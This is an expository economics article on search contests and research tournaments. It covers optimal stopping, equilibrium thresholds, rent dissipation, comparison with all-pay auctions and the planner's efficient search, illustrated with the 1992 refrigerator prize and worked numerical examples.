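# Oversearch and Undersearch in Tournaments: How the Prize and the Cost of Search Decide Whether Competition Wastes Effort

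## A contest in which people pay to search

In a search contest, each player pays for attempts of uncertain quality, decides when to stop, and keeps one result. The player with the best result wins a prize. Economists also call these contests research tournaments or innovation contests. The theory of search contests combines two older theories, optimal search theory, which explains when one person should stop looking, and contest theory, which explains how much rivals will spend to win a reward.

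In 1992 a consortium of 24 American electric utilities offered $30 million to the manufacturer with the best design for a refrigerator free of ozone-depleting chemicals and at least 25 percent more efficient than federal standards required. Fourteen manufacturers sent proposals, and the consortium asked two of them, Whirlpool and Frigidaire, for prototypes. In June 1993 it gave the award to Whirlpool. Frigidaire, which had also paid for a prototype, received none of the money. *Market Transformation*, Lee and Conger's evaluation of the program, reports that the winning models were at least 29.7 percent more efficient than the standard required.

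If the utilities had offered $3 million, perhaps neither firm would have tried very hard, whereas $300 million might have led both to keep trying designs long after a slightly better refrigerator was worth the extra engineering. Davis and Davis (2004), in *How Effective are Prizes as Incentives to Innovation?*, explain that a prize that is too small attracts too few resources, and one that is too large diverts them from better uses. They studied prizes for motorized flight, human-powered flight and efficient refrigerators, and found no evidence that any sponsor had calculated the social value of the prize beforehand. The utilities came closest, since each based its contribution on the savings it expected. But those savings show only what a good refrigerator is worth, not how much engineering a given prize will bring about.

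Competitors notice the size of a prize. Paul MacCready, whose team won the Kremer Prize for human-powered flight, had shown no interest in it until he realized that it was roughly equal to a $100,000 debt he owed. When does a prize lead competitors to search too much or too little?

### The model

Erkurt and Ozdenoren (2026), in *Distribution-Free Equilibrium in Search Contests*, model a contest among N players, where N is at least two. The players are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average gain, so they value a sure $50 and an even chance of $100 equally. A player may pay a cost c for a draw, which is one attempt that yields a result of random quality. After seeing the result, she either stops and keeps it or pays c to draw again, as often as she likes. Nobody sees what the others have found or whether they have stopped. Once everyone has stopped, the player with the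 best result receives a fixed prize W and the rest receive nothing. Cost, prize and quality are measured in the same units, such as millions of dollars.

Each result's quality is drawn from a distribution F, where F(x) is the chance that a single draw is worse than x. All players draw from the same distribution, and the draws are independent. A result's quantile is its rank in that distribution. A refrigerator design at quantile 0.9 is better than 90 percent of the designs an attempt might have produced, however many kilowatt-hours it uses.

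A player's threshold is the lowest quality at which she stops searching, and her acceptance probability is the chance that a single draw reaches it. If that probability is p and each draw costs c, she makes 1/p draws on average and expects to spend c/p. For example, if one draw in five is good enough, she makes five draws on average and expects to spend 5c.

Models differ on whether they allow recall, which means going back to an earlier draw. Recall matters when there is a deadline. With unlimited draws it makes no difference here, because a player who searches until she reaches her threshold has no use for anything she found below it.

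### One searcher alone

Without rivals or a prize, the contest becomes a problem in which a lone searcher keeps the full value of whatever she finds. George Stigler studied this kind of problem in 1961 for buyers looking for a low price, and John McCall did so in 1970 for workers weighing job offers. Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) extended the theory to sources that differ in cost and potential reward. It models each source as a closed box that the searcher pays to open.

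Suppose the searcher has a result worth z in hand. Another draw costs c and helps only if it beats z, in which case she gains the difference. She should draw again as long as the expected improvement, counting a failure as zero, exceeds c. Her stopping value r is therefore the point at which the two are equal:

c = the expected value of max(x − r, 0)

*Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) gives a small example. A school is worth 1, 2 or 5 to a student, with probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter, and a visit, which reveals the value, costs 0.25. Assume that she must visit before she can enroll. If her best alternative is worth 4, a visit gives her a one-in-four chance of gaining 1, so the expected gain of 0.25 equals the cost, and r is 4. She should visit if her best alternative is worth less than 4, but not if it is worth more.

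Now let values be uniform between 0 and 1, so that every value in that range is equally likely and quality and quantile coincide. A draw beats r with probability 1 − r, and when it does, the average improvement is half the remaining distance, (1 − r)/2. The condition becomes

(1 − r)² / 2 = c

With c = 0.1, this gives r ≈ 0.553. The searcher accepts a draw with probability 0.447, so on average she draws 2.24 times and spends 0.224. The results she accepts average 0.776. Her expected gain net of search costs is 0.553, which equals r.

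The two values match because at r she is indifferent between keeping what she has and searching on, so searching on must also be worth r. Because she never runs out of draws, searching on is worth the same after ten failures as it was at the start. Weitzman used this reasoning to interpret his stopping value, the "reservation price," as the expected value of searching optimally through an endless supply of identical boxes.

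Other thresholds do worse in both directions (values uniform on 0 to 1, c = 0.1):

| Threshold | Acceptance probability | Average draws | Average cost | Average result | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 1.43 | 0.143 | 0.650 | 0.507 |
| 0.553 | 0.447 | 2.24 | 0.224 | 0.776 | 0.553 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 5.00 | 0.500 | 0.900 | 0.400 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 10.00 | 1.000 | 0.950 | −0.050 |

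A searcher who holds out for 0.8 is no better off than one who takes her first result. If she holds out for 0.9, she spends, on average, as much as the best possible result is worth.

The condition depends only on results better than r. As Weitzman pointed out, rearranging the probabilities of results below the stopping value doesn't change it, but spreading out the good results raises it. For example, a draw that yields 1 or 0 with equal odds has the same mean as the uniform draw, 0.5. At the same cost of 0.1, however, the all-or-nothing draw has a stopping value of 0.8, because success takes two attempts on average and so costs 0.2.

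Weitzman's example is a research department with two technologies to try, of which it will use at most one. The alpha project costs 15, takes one period, and saves either 100 or 55 with equal probability. The omega project costs 20, takes two periods, and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. With interest at 10 percent a period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone 19.7. Yet starting with omega is worth slightly more than starting with alpha (56.3 against 55.9), because the search ends if omega succeeds and the department can still try alpha if it fails.

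### What competition changes

A person searching alone pays the full cost of each draw and keeps the full improvement, so the stopping rule that is best for her is also best for society. In a contest, a draw earns the prize only if it beats the rivals' draws, and the prize does not grow with the draw's quality.

Two players compete for a prize of 1, with values between 0 and 1 as before. To make the arithmetic easy, suppose one has stopped at 0.80 and the other knows it, although the model rules this out. The second player gets nothing if she holds 0.79, but finding 0.81 would win her the entire prize. That would raise the best available result by 0.01 and her own income by 1, all of it at her rival's expense. She would therefore be willing to spend 0.5 on a search that is worth 0.01 to everyone together.

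Once she holds 0.81, her position is reversed. She has already won, so a better result would earn her nothing more, and she stops searching however cheap the next draw is. A result of 0.99 would still be worth 0.18 more to the sponsor.

In the actual contest the players don't know how their rivals are doing, so these jumps become changes in the probability of winning, but the mismatch remains. A player weighs the cost of a draw against W times the increase in her chance of winning, and that increase lowers her rivals' chances by the same total amount. Society's gain is the expected improvement in the best result. The chance to take the prize from someone else pushes players to search too much, while the lack of any reward for quality beyond what wins pushes them to search too little. W scales only the private gain, so its size determines which effect is stronger.

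Economists judge whether competitors search too much or too little by comparing them with an imagined planner, who sets the players' threshold to maximize the quality of the best result minus the total cost of search. Competitors oversearch when they use a higher threshold than the planner would choose for the same number of players, and undersearch when they use a lower one. A contest with oversearch may well produce an excellent refrigerator, but the last improvements cost more than they were worth.

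Oversearch and undersearch describe the players' policy, not their luck. A player with a sensible threshold may still need twelve draws to reach it, or may find something superb on the first. Taylor (1995), in *Digging for Golden Carrots*, brought this kind of model to research tournaments and describes a well-designed tournament as one that balances the probability of overshooting the ideal quality against the probability of falling short. Overshooting and falling short are outcomes, so they vary from one run of a contest to the next even when the players' policies stay the same.

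### Where a fixed prize fits

Sponsors often don't pay for quality directly. Taylor's explanation is that sponsors cannot observe how much research a firm does and courts cannot verify how good the result is, so a contract that pays for effort or quality is hard to enforce. Announcing in advance a prize for the best entry avoids both problems.

Some historical contests come close to this. Fullerton, Linster and colleagues (1999), in *Acquisition Reform*, cite the Rainhill Trials of 1829, in which the Liverpool and Manchester Railway offered a first prize of £500 to choose a locomotive for Britain's first passenger railroad. George and Robert Stephenson won with the Rocket, which reached 46 kilometers an hour. Ten kilometers an hour more would not have raised the prize. Their modern example, the US Air Force's 1991 competition for a new fighter aircraft, fits less well. Lockheed's win led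 to a production contract with an estimated worth of more than $90 billion, but the value of such a contract to the winner depends on the profit left after the aircraft are built.

The size of the refrigerator prize also varied with sales. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A Cool $30 Million*, Whirlpool was to collect it as rebates of about $120 for each refrigerator sold, so it would receive the full $30 million only if it sold 250,000. Davis and Davis report that sales fell 30 to 35 percent short of the target and that Whirlpool ended production early. Its reward thus depended on what buyers thought of the product as well as on beating Frigidaire. Davis and Davis also count the publicity, including a display at the White House, as a return in its own right.

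Frigidaire lost, but it still got something from its work. It told the newspaper that it had already put some of its design advances into current models and planned super-efficient ones of its own. The tournament model treats a losing result as worthless to everyone, so it would overstate the waste if applied to all of Frigidaire's spending.

Erkurt and Ozdenoren give AI laboratories testing model architectures and pharmaceutical firms screening drug candidates as examples of search for a fixed prize. The best result wins the prize, however good or bad it is. Markets fit that description only in part, because a drug that beats its rival by a wide margin will usually sell better than one that barely beats it. The prospect of higher sales gives a firm some reason to keep searching after it is likely to win. This weakens the tendency to undersearch, but it does not remove the incentive to search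 merely to take a rival's customers.

The search contest assumes independent draws, so it leaves out learning from one attempt to the next, which Weitzman also listed among the things his own model left out. Whirlpool won by refining its most efficient existing technology, and engineers who do that start each attempt from what they learned from the last one. The model better fits screening a library of unrelated chemical compounds, where repeated draws come from an unchanging distribution.

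## Why a larger prize brings more search

Each player in a search contest chooses a threshold without seeing what the others do, so her best choice depends on what she expects of them. Game theorists solve such problems by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could gain by changing hers alone. Because the players here are identical, it is natural to start with a symmetric equilibrium, in which they all use the same threshold. *Search Contests* (Ozdenoren and Erkurt, 2026), the August revision of the paper that supplied the model above, shows that exactly one symmetric equilibrium exists when players can draw as often as they like and the prize exceeds the total cost of one draw per player (W > Nc).

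### The worst result anyone keeps

Suppose everyone uses the threshold λ, so each draw is acceptable with probability p = 1 − F(λ). Because nobody stops below λ and draws are unlimited, every rival ends the contest with a result better than λ.

A player who has just drawn exactly λ has the worst result that anyone in the contest would keep. It beats nobody, so stopping on it is worth zero.

The continuation value V, the value of searching on, must then be zero as well. Otherwise λ would not be her threshold. If V were positive, she would refuse a result at λ or just above it, because it would have almost no chance of winning. If V were negative, she would keep a result below λ and lose rather than draw again.

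It remains to express V in terms of p. She makes 1/p draws on average and spends c/p. Whatever she ends up with comes from the same range as her rivals' results, with the same odds, so she wins with probability 1/N. Therefore

V = W/N − c/p = 0, which gives p = Nc/W

Ozdenoren and Erkurt derive this from a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of searching on through what the next draw may bring. Let G(x) be the share of acceptable results that are worse than x. A player who stops at x beats one rival with probability G(x) and all N − 1 of them with probability G(x) raised to the power N − 1. So

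V = −c + the expected value of max(W · G(x)^(N−1), V)

With V = 0, only a draw above λ brings her anything. She gets one with probability p, and its rank G(x) among acceptable results is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, so the average of G(x)^(N−1) is 1/N. The equation reduces to c = pW/N, the same condition as before. Each draw costs c and wins W with probability p/N, so its expected winnings equal its cost.

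Only one value of p satisfies the condition, and only one threshold produces that p, so there is only one symmetric equilibrium.

### Two players and a prize of 1

With N = 2, c = 0.1 and W = 1, the acceptance probability is 0.2. Each player accepts only the top 20 percent of possible results, so on average she takes five draws and spends 0.5. She wins half the time, so she breaks even on average.

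To see that neither player can do better, let one of them keep to the top 20 percent while the other tries different thresholds:

| She accepts the top | Average draws | Average cost | Chance of winning | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 40% | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 20% | 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 10% | 10 | 1.00 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 5% | 20 | 2.00 | 0.875 | −1.125 |

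If she holds out for the top 10 percent, her result falls in the better half of her rival's range, and she wins three times out of four. But this takes ten draws on average, which cost as much as the prize. A lower threshold neither helps nor hurts her, because each draw raises her expected winnings by what it costs, whether or not she makes another.

Even if lower thresholds are just as good, the two players could not profit for long by lowering theirs together. If both accepted the top 40 percent, each would spend 0.25, win half the time and keep a profit of 0.25. But a player who drew a result at the new threshold would be sure to lose with it, while searching on would be worth at least 0.25, so she would reject it. Her rival would reason the same way, and the profit would disappear.

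### What a larger prize changes

If the prize doubled to 2 and both players kept accepting the top 20 percent of results, each would still spend 0.5 and win half the time, for an average profit of 0.5. A player with a result near the old threshold would then do better to keep searching.

The players choose without seeing each other's choices, but the logic is easier to follow if they take turns. If one player accepts only the top 20 percent of draws, the other's best choice is now the top 14 percent. The first player's best response is then the top 12 percent, the second's is the top 11 percent, and so on. The steps get smaller because a more demanding rival makes every draw less likely to win. Their choices converge on the top 10 percent, where each player takes ten draws on average and spends 1.

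The same formula gives the result for any prize (N = 2, c = 0.1; the threshold column assumes quality uniform on 0 to 1):

| Prize | Acceptance probability | Threshold | Average draws each | Average cost each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
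| 20 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 100 | 10 | 20 |

The number of draws rises in proportion to the prize, but the threshold rises more slowly as the prize grows, because there is less room above it. Doubling the prize from 0.25 to 0.5 raises the threshold by 0.4, while doubling it from 1 to 2 raises the threshold by only 0.1.

In Ozdenoren and Erkurt's formula, a larger prize W lowers the acceptance probability, Nc/W, which means a higher threshold. The March 2026 version of their paper mistakenly describes the threshold as "decreasing in W", though the rest of that sentence is correct that a larger prize induces more search. In the August version, the threshold rises with W.

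### Why only the ratio of cost to prize matters

A player's expected profit is the prize W times her chance of winning, minus the cost per draw c times her average number of draws. Dividing this by W gives her chance of winning minus c/W times her average number of draws, and doesn't change which threshold is best. Two firms competing for $30 million at $3 million an attempt should therefore behave like two students competing for $1,000 at $100 an attempt. In both cases c/W is 0.1, and each player accepts only draws in the top 20 percent.

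Halving the cost of a draw therefore has the same effect on thresholds as doubling the prize. In the example with a prize of 1, lowering the cost to 0.05 would lead each player to hold out for the top 10 percent and take ten draws instead of five, so each would still spend 0.5. Cheaper draws improve the results but save the players nothing, because competition leads them to spend the whole saving on more draws.

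The equilibrium does not depend on the distribution of quality. A player wins if her result is better than her rivals' by any margin, so she cares about its rank, not its quality as such. Ranks have the same distribution in every contest, so one draw in five lands in the top fifth whether the draws are refrigerator designs or chemical compounds. Stretching or squeezing the scale of quality therefore does not change any player's chance of winning. Ozdenoren and Erkurt call an equilibrium with this property distribution-free.

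The distribution does matter for a lone searcher, who keeps the quality itself. In the earlier uniform example, with a cost of 0.1, she accepted 44.7 percent of draws. Ozdenoren and Erkurt compare this with an exponential distribution of mean 1, in which most values are small but a few are very large. Her acceptance probability then equals the cost, c, so she accepts only 10 percent of draws and takes ten on average instead of 2.24.

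Two contestants competing for a prize of 1 accept the top 20 percent under either distribution, but that means a quality threshold of 0.8 in the uniform case and about 1.61 in the exponential case. A sponsor can therefore predict from N, c and W how many attempts a prize will bring, but not how good the winning entry will be.

### Competition uses up the prize

With p = Nc/W, each player expects to make W/(Nc) draws and to spend W/N. Together, the N players spend W on average, which is exactly what the sponsor pays out. Economists call this full rent dissipation. The rent is the profit that competitors would like to keep, and they dissipate it by spending the prize's value on trying to win it.

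In the example, the winner still comes out 0.5 ahead on average, since she receives 1 after spending 0.5, and the loser ends up 0.5 behind. The number of draws varies a good deal, and about one player in nine needs more than ten and so spends more than the prize is worth. Continuing past the tenth draw is not a mistake, because further search is worth as much then as it was at the start.

Players who expect zero profit are indifferent between entering and staying out, so even a small entry fee, with nothing else changed, would deter some of them.

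The idea of rent dissipation comes from work that Gordon Tullock began in 1967 on firms that lobby for monopolies and other government favors. Spending on lobbying is largely a loss to society because it decides who gets the favor without producing anything. Many economists therefore used the value of a contested favor to estimate the social cost of the lobbying for it. In a search contest, spending produces better results, so full dissipation does not by itself mean that competitors search too much. They dissipate a prize of 0.25 as fully as a prize of 20. Whether the results justify the cost depends on how the competitors' threshold compares with the planner's. Only the planner's threshold depends on the distribution of quality.

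### The all-pay auction

Estimating the social cost from the value of the favor assumed that many lobbyists compete. Hillman and Samet (1987), in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders*, showed that two are enough. They studied what is now called an all-pay auction, in which everyone pays her bid and the highest bidder takes the prize. It resembles a search contest without the luck, because each player decides how much to spend and the biggest spender wins.

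Such an auction has no equilibrium in pure strategies, meaning one in which each player settles on a definite bid. If there were one, all positive bids would have to be equal, because anyone bidding a positive amount below the highest bid would lose and still pay, and so would do better to bid zero. But if several players tied at that bid, any of them could win outright by adding a cent. If only one player made it, she could bid slightly less and still win. And if everybody bid zero, any player could win the prize by bidding a cent.

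The bidders must therefore randomize, which game theorists call using a mixed strategy. With two bidders and a prize V, Hillman and Samet found that each should draw her bid at random from 0 to V, with every amount equally likely. A bid of x then wins with probability x/V, so it brings in x on average and costs x. Every bid in this range therefore earns zero profit on average, so no bidder has reason to prefer one to another. Each spends V/2 on average. With n bidders instead of two, each leans toward smaller bids and spends V/n on average, so the expected total is still V.

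Profits are zero for much the same reason in both models. The lowest bid, zero, beats nobody and earns nothing, so every other bid that a player is willing to make must also earn nothing. In the search contest, a result at the threshold plays the same role as a bid of zero. Ozdenoren and Erkurt explain that the models differ because players in a search contest cannot choose a score directly. They choose a threshold, which yields a random result at a random cost. Two players with the same threshold almost never tie, and a slightly higher threshold improves a player's chances only slightly, so nobody can guarantee a win by setting a threshold just above her rival's. Players can therefore use a definite threshold, without randomizing their choices as bidders must, because the draws are already random.

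Full dissipation holds only on average in either model. Baye, de Vries and Kovenock (1999), in *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests*, calculated how often bidders in an all-pay auction together spend more than the prize is worth. Two bidders do so half the time, and the figure falls toward 44 percent as the number of bidders grows. In the search example with a prize of 1, it happens about 38 percent of the time. The two players overspend when they need more than ten draws between them, which has the same probability as ten draws containing at most one acceptable result.

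Contenders' attitude to risk also affects how much they spend. Hillman and Samet note that those who dislike risk spend less than the prize is worth, because the return is uncertain.

The share of the prize spent on search also depends on how equal the players are. Suppose that one of two searchers pays 0.05 per draw, her rival pays 0.1, and the prize is 1. In equilibrium the low-cost player accepts only draws in the top 20 percent, and her rival accepts those in the top 40 percent. Each spends 0.25 on average. The low-cost player wins three times out of four and makes an average profit of 0.5, while her rival breaks even, so only half of the prize goes on search. *The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) restates a similar result from earlier work by Hillman and Riley. In an all-pay auction, the strongest bidder's profit depends on her advantage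 over the second strongest, and if she can bid at half her only rival's cost, she also keeps half the prize.

### Prizes too small for everyone

So far the prize W has exceeded Nc, the total cost of one draw by each player. When W equals Nc, the acceptance probability reaches 1. Each player draws once, keeps whatever she finds, and breaks even on average. With two players and a cost of 0.1 per draw, this happens at a prize of 0.2.

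At a prize of 0.15, two entrants would each expect to win 0.075 and pay 0.1. A lone entrant would be sure to win and would make 0.05. Ozdenoren and Erkurt describe a symmetric equilibrium in which each player enters with a probability that makes the other's expected profit from entering zero, which here is two-thirds. There is then a one-in-nine chance that nobody enters and the sponsor keeps the prize.

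If the prize is 0.1 or less, nobody gains by entering, even as the only entrant. Between 0.1 and 0.2, a larger prize brings more search by making entry more likely, and above 0.2 it does so by raising the threshold.

Even when players enter only some of the time, they make no profit on average. At a prize of 0.15, their expected spending is 0.133, which is the prize times the eight-in-nine chance that somebody enters. Hillman and Samet found the same pattern in all-pay auctions that require a minimum bid. Some of these auctions attract no bids, so average total spending is less than the full prize but equals the average amount the sponsor awards.

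### Identical players with different thresholds

With two identical players, there are no equilibria in which one is choosier than the other. Ozdenoren and Erkurt prove this by supposing that the first player has the lower threshold. A result at her threshold can never beat the second player, so her continuation value is zero, as in the symmetric case. In the example, where the cost is 0.1 and the prize is 1, it is zero only if the second player accepts exactly the top 20 percent of results. But the second player would do that only if the first did too, which contradicts the supposition that their thresholds differ. If the first accepted the top 40 percent, for instance, the second would do best to accept the top 28 percent.

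With three or more players, asymmetric equilibria do exist. Ozdenoren and Erkurt distinguish passive players, who have a lower threshold and earn nothing, from active players, whose threshold is higher. Take three players, again with a cost of 0.1 and a prize of 1. In the symmetric equilibrium all of them accept the top 30 percent. But there is also an equilibrium with two passive players and one active player:

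| Player | Accepts the top | Average draws | Average cost | Chance of winning | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each passive player | 35.6% | 2.81 | 0.281 | 0.281 | 0 |
| The active player | 26.7% | 3.75 | 0.375 | 0.438 | 0.063 |

The active player can beat both of the others even with a result at her own threshold, so searching earns her a sixteenth of the prize. Total spending is therefore 0.94 of the prize instead of all of it. In all-pay auctions with three or more equal bidders, by contrast, each bidder earns zero and expected bids add up to the full prize. Baye and colleagues showed that this holds in every one of a continuum of asymmetric equilibria, many more than Hillman and Samet had thought existed.

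The asymmetric search equilibrium is fragile. A quarter of the results that a passive player keeps are worse than anything the active player would accept, so they are certain to lose. The passive player keeps them only because another draw is also worth nothing to her, and only this indifference keeps her at 35.6 percent. She could copy the active player's threshold and still break even. If both passive players did so, all three would lose about 0.04 on average, and the active player would want a different threshold. If players refuse every result that is certain to lose, only the symmetric equilibrium survives.

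Limiting the number of draws removes the indifference. An active player may run out of draws and end up with a poor result. Other poor results then have some chance of winning, so a passive player is no longer indifferent between keeping and discarding them. Taylor's proof for tournaments with a deadline, on which Ozdenoren and Erkurt rely, shows that any finite limit leaves a single, symmetric equilibrium when players can go back to earlier draws. A limit also leaves the players some profit, but as the limit grows, that profit shrinks toward zero and their spending approaches the full prize.

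## How much search would be best

A prize of 1 leads two competitors to hold out for the top 20 percent of results when a draw costs 0.1. Whether they should depends on what the planner would have them do. The planner chooses one threshold b for all N players, who then search as they do in the contest, without seeing each other's results. A higher threshold improves the best result but takes more draws to reach. Ozdenoren and Erkurt write the planner's objective as

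net gain = expected best of the N accepted results − Nc / (1 − F(b))

The second term is the total cost of search, since each player makes 1/(1 − F(b)) draws on average. The prize does not appear, because it only moves money from the sponsor to the winner.

### The planner's stopping rule

To find the best threshold, compare what a slight increase in b adds to each term. Let G_b(x) be the share of accepted results that are worse than x, and let K be the highest possible quality. The best of N results is worse than x only if all N of them are, which has probability G_b(x)^N, so

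expected best = K − ∫ G_b(x)^N dx, over x from b to K

Raising b removes the worst accepted results, which lowers G_b(x) at the rate f(b)(1 − F(x)) / (1 − F(b))², where f is the density of F. The expected best therefore rises at the rate

N f(b) / (1 − F(b))² × ∫ G_b(x)^(N−1) (1 − F(x)) dx

while the total cost rises at the rate N f(b) / (1 − F(b))² × c. The factor in front is the same in both, so at the best threshold

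∫ G_b(x)^(N−1) (1 − F(x)) dx = c, over x from b to K

The left side is the expected improvement in the overall best from one more draw. When a player holds a result exactly at b, all her rivals end with something better, so another draw improves the overall best only if it beats all of theirs. For any quality x, G_b(x)^(N−1) is the chance that all the rivals are below x, and 1 − F(x) is the chance that the new draw is above it. Their product is the chance that the draw lifts the best result past x, and adding up these chances over all x gives the expected improvement. With a single player there are no rivals to beat, so the condition becomes the lone searcher's rule.

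As b rises, the left side of the condition falls steadily, because the rivals' results are better and another draw has less room to improve on them. Another draw is worth more than it costs below the best threshold and less than it costs above it, so the net gain has a single peak. If a draw costs more than it would add even when everyone keeps her first result, the planner has each player draw once. With two players and uniform values between 0 and 1, that happens when c exceeds one-sixth.

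For these two players the left side is (1 − b)²/6. At a cost of 0.1 the best threshold is 0.225, so each player should accept 77 percent of draws:

| Threshold | Average best result | Total search cost | Net gain | Improvement from one more draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.200 | 0.467 | 0.167 |
| 0.225 | 0.742 | 0.258 | 0.484 | 0.100 |
| 0.4 | 0.800 | 0.333 | 0.467 | 0.060 |
| 0.6 | 0.867 | 0.500 | 0.367 | 0.027 |
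| 0.8 | 0.933 | 1.000 | −0.067 | 0.007 |

The last row is the equilibrium with a prize of 1. For a player with a result at the threshold, another draw brings an expected 0.1 in prize money, which just covers its cost, but improves the best result by only 0.007 on average. The winning entry is excellent, but everyone together would have been better off if nobody had searched.

### Why the distribution matters to the planner

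Competitors care only about the rank of their results, but the planner values an improvement from 0.90 to 1.90 much more than one from 0.90 to 0.91.

Suppose quality rises ten times as fast as before above quantile 0.9 of the uniform distribution, so that the best possible result is worth 1.9 instead of 1, while results up to that quantile keep their quality. For a given prize, competitors accept the same share of draws as before. The best threshold, however, rises from 0.225 to 0.4, which lowers the planner's acceptance probability from 77 to 60 percent. Results near 0.4 are worth the same as before, but another draw is worth more because it might land in the top tenth.

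Ozdenoren and Erkurt point out that results below the threshold don't affect the planner's choice, just as they didn't affect the lone searcher's. Knowing what a typical attempt produces therefore does little to help a sponsor work out how much search is worthwhile. The answer depends on how good the rare successes are, and few sponsors will have seen many of those.

With exponentially distributed values of mean 1, the planner would have two players accept only the top 20 percent of draws, compared with the top 77 percent in the uniform case. Searching too little also does more harm. If both players keep their first draws, the net gain is 0.81 below its maximum, compared with 0.017 below in the uniform case.

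### The cost of duplication

So far the planner has had to work with N searchers. If we keep that restriction, effort is wasted only when the searchers use the wrong threshold. A stricter standard of waste also allows the planner to give the whole job to one person.

In the uniform example, a lone searcher nets 0.553, while two players using the best common threshold net 0.484. The difference of 0.069 is the cost of duplication. On average, the pair spends more than the lone searcher (0.258 rather than 0.224), and its best result is worth less (0.742 rather than 0.776). Both players have to find something acceptable, even though the sponsor will use only one result, and neither knows when the other has already found something excellent.

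The two standards can lead to very different assessments of the same contest. With a prize of 1, the net gain is 0.619 below what a lone searcher would achieve, with 0.550 of the shortfall due to a threshold that is too high and only 0.069 due to duplication. With a prize of 0.2, each player draws once and the shortfall is 0.086. Most of that is due to duplication, and raising the prize could recover only 0.017.

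Oversearch is judged with the number of competitors fixed at N. Two competitors who hold out for 0.4 are therefore oversearching, even though a person searching alone should hold out for more.

The figure of 0.484 also depends on both players using the same threshold. If one kept her first draw and the other held out for a draw in the top 57 percent, they would net 0.494, because one player would do more of the searching. But no fixed prize would lead two identical players to search this way, since their only equilibrium is symmetric. The common threshold is therefore the fairer benchmark for a contest.

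Duplication takes a different form when players choose where to look. Bavly, Heller and Schreiber (2020), in *Social Welfare in Search Games with Asymmetric Information*, study players with private information who search among locations for a prize. If several players search the right location, each receives less, but society gains no more than if one had found it. The paper gives conditions under which an equilibrium still achieves the highest social payoff possible under any combination of strategies. These players can avoid duplication by searching different locations, but players in a search contest cannot, because they all draw from the same distribution.

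Duplication is wasteful only to the extent that losing results are useless. Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015) contrast sponsors of research tournaments, who may care only about the best solution, with sales managers, who may run a contest to raise total sales. If every result counted in full, the planner would have each of the two players keep searching until she found a result worth at least 0.553, the same threshold as for a player searching alone.

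### Why a sponsor may still want rivals

If one of the two players leaves a contest for a fixed prize, the other wins with any result, so she draws once and stops. Her problem is therefore different from the lone searcher's. The sponsor gets a result worth 0.5 on average at a cost of 0.1, for a net gain of 0.4. Two players with the right threshold achieve a net gain of 0.484, so the second player is worth having despite the duplication.

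To get 0.553 from one person, the sponsor would have to reward her for searching well, which is hard when the sponsor can't observe effort and courts can't verify quality. Suppose the sponsor offered 0.224, just enough to cover her expected costs, for any result of at least 0.553. If she delivered a result worth 0.6, the sponsor could claim it was worth only 0.5 and refuse to pay. In a contest, the sponsor must pay the prize to someone, so it gains nothing by understating the quality of the entries.

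Che and Gale (2003), in *Optimal Design of Research Contests*, add two conditions that make a lone supplier hard to motivate. First, the supplier cannot profit by marketing the innovation directly; if she could, the market would reward her for quality. Second, the buyer cannot demand payment up front. If the supplier could pay the buyer in advance for the right to everything the invention earned, she would have the same incentives as the lone searcher.

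Handing the search to one agent is also more promising if she has her own reasons to look. *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (2018) examines a decision-maker who lets an agent search and then evaluates her proposal. In the paper's example, a regulator judges a merger that companies have designed. The companies want a good deal for themselves, so the regulator's difficulty is that the merger they prefer may not be the best one for the public. A contestant who cares only about the prize has no preference among possible submissions, so without a rival she would submit the first thing she found.

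Another option is to promise the innovator future work. *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation* (Che, Iossa and Rey, 2020) considers a buyer who cannot verify research effort and doesn't know each firm's cost of carrying out the resulting project. The best arrangement relies mainly on the contract for that project, supplemented by a cash prize. In awarding the contract, the buyer favors the innovator if the innovation's value exceeds a threshold and puts her at a disadvantage if it doesn't. This gives a researcher a reason to keep looking for something valuable, but favoring her may mean passing over a firm that could do the work more cheaply.

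### The value of speed

The comparison between one searcher and two has also assumed that delay costs nothing. If each draw takes a month, the lone searcher needs 2.24 months on average, while two people searching at once with a threshold of 0.225 take an average of 1.53 months for both to finish. When a month's delay costs slightly more than 0.1, about as much as a draw, two searchers do better than one, even if the planner adjusts the threshold in each case to allow for the delay. At that point the planner would have each of the two draw only once.

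*The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson 1959), a study for the US Air Force, gives other reasons for parallel work. Such work is most clearly worthwhile when the Air Force seeks a large technical advance, doesn't know which of several approaches is best, and can build prototypes cheaply compared with the whole system. Nelson's approaches differ, so an early comparison can keep the Air Force from committing to the wrong one. In the search contest, all draws come from a single known distribution, so early draws can't show that one approach is better than another. The contest may therefore overstate the cost of duplication in real research.

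*Pandora's Box Problem With Time Constraints* (2024) extends Weitzman's problem to include delay. Each box takes time to process, the cost of opening it may change, and a reward may lose value between its discovery and its use. A deadline is an extreme case, in which opening a box too late has an infinite cost. A refrigerator design that is excellent in June may be ordinary by the following year, so a planner who expects such losses should settle for a less valuable design and stop searching sooner.

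### Whose gains count

The planner's objective treats a dollar in a competitor's pocket as equal to a dollar in the sponsor's. A sponsor may see this differently. Ozdenoren and Erkurt therefore give the competitors' profits a weight α between 0 and 1:

welfare = expected best result − W + α (W − total search cost)

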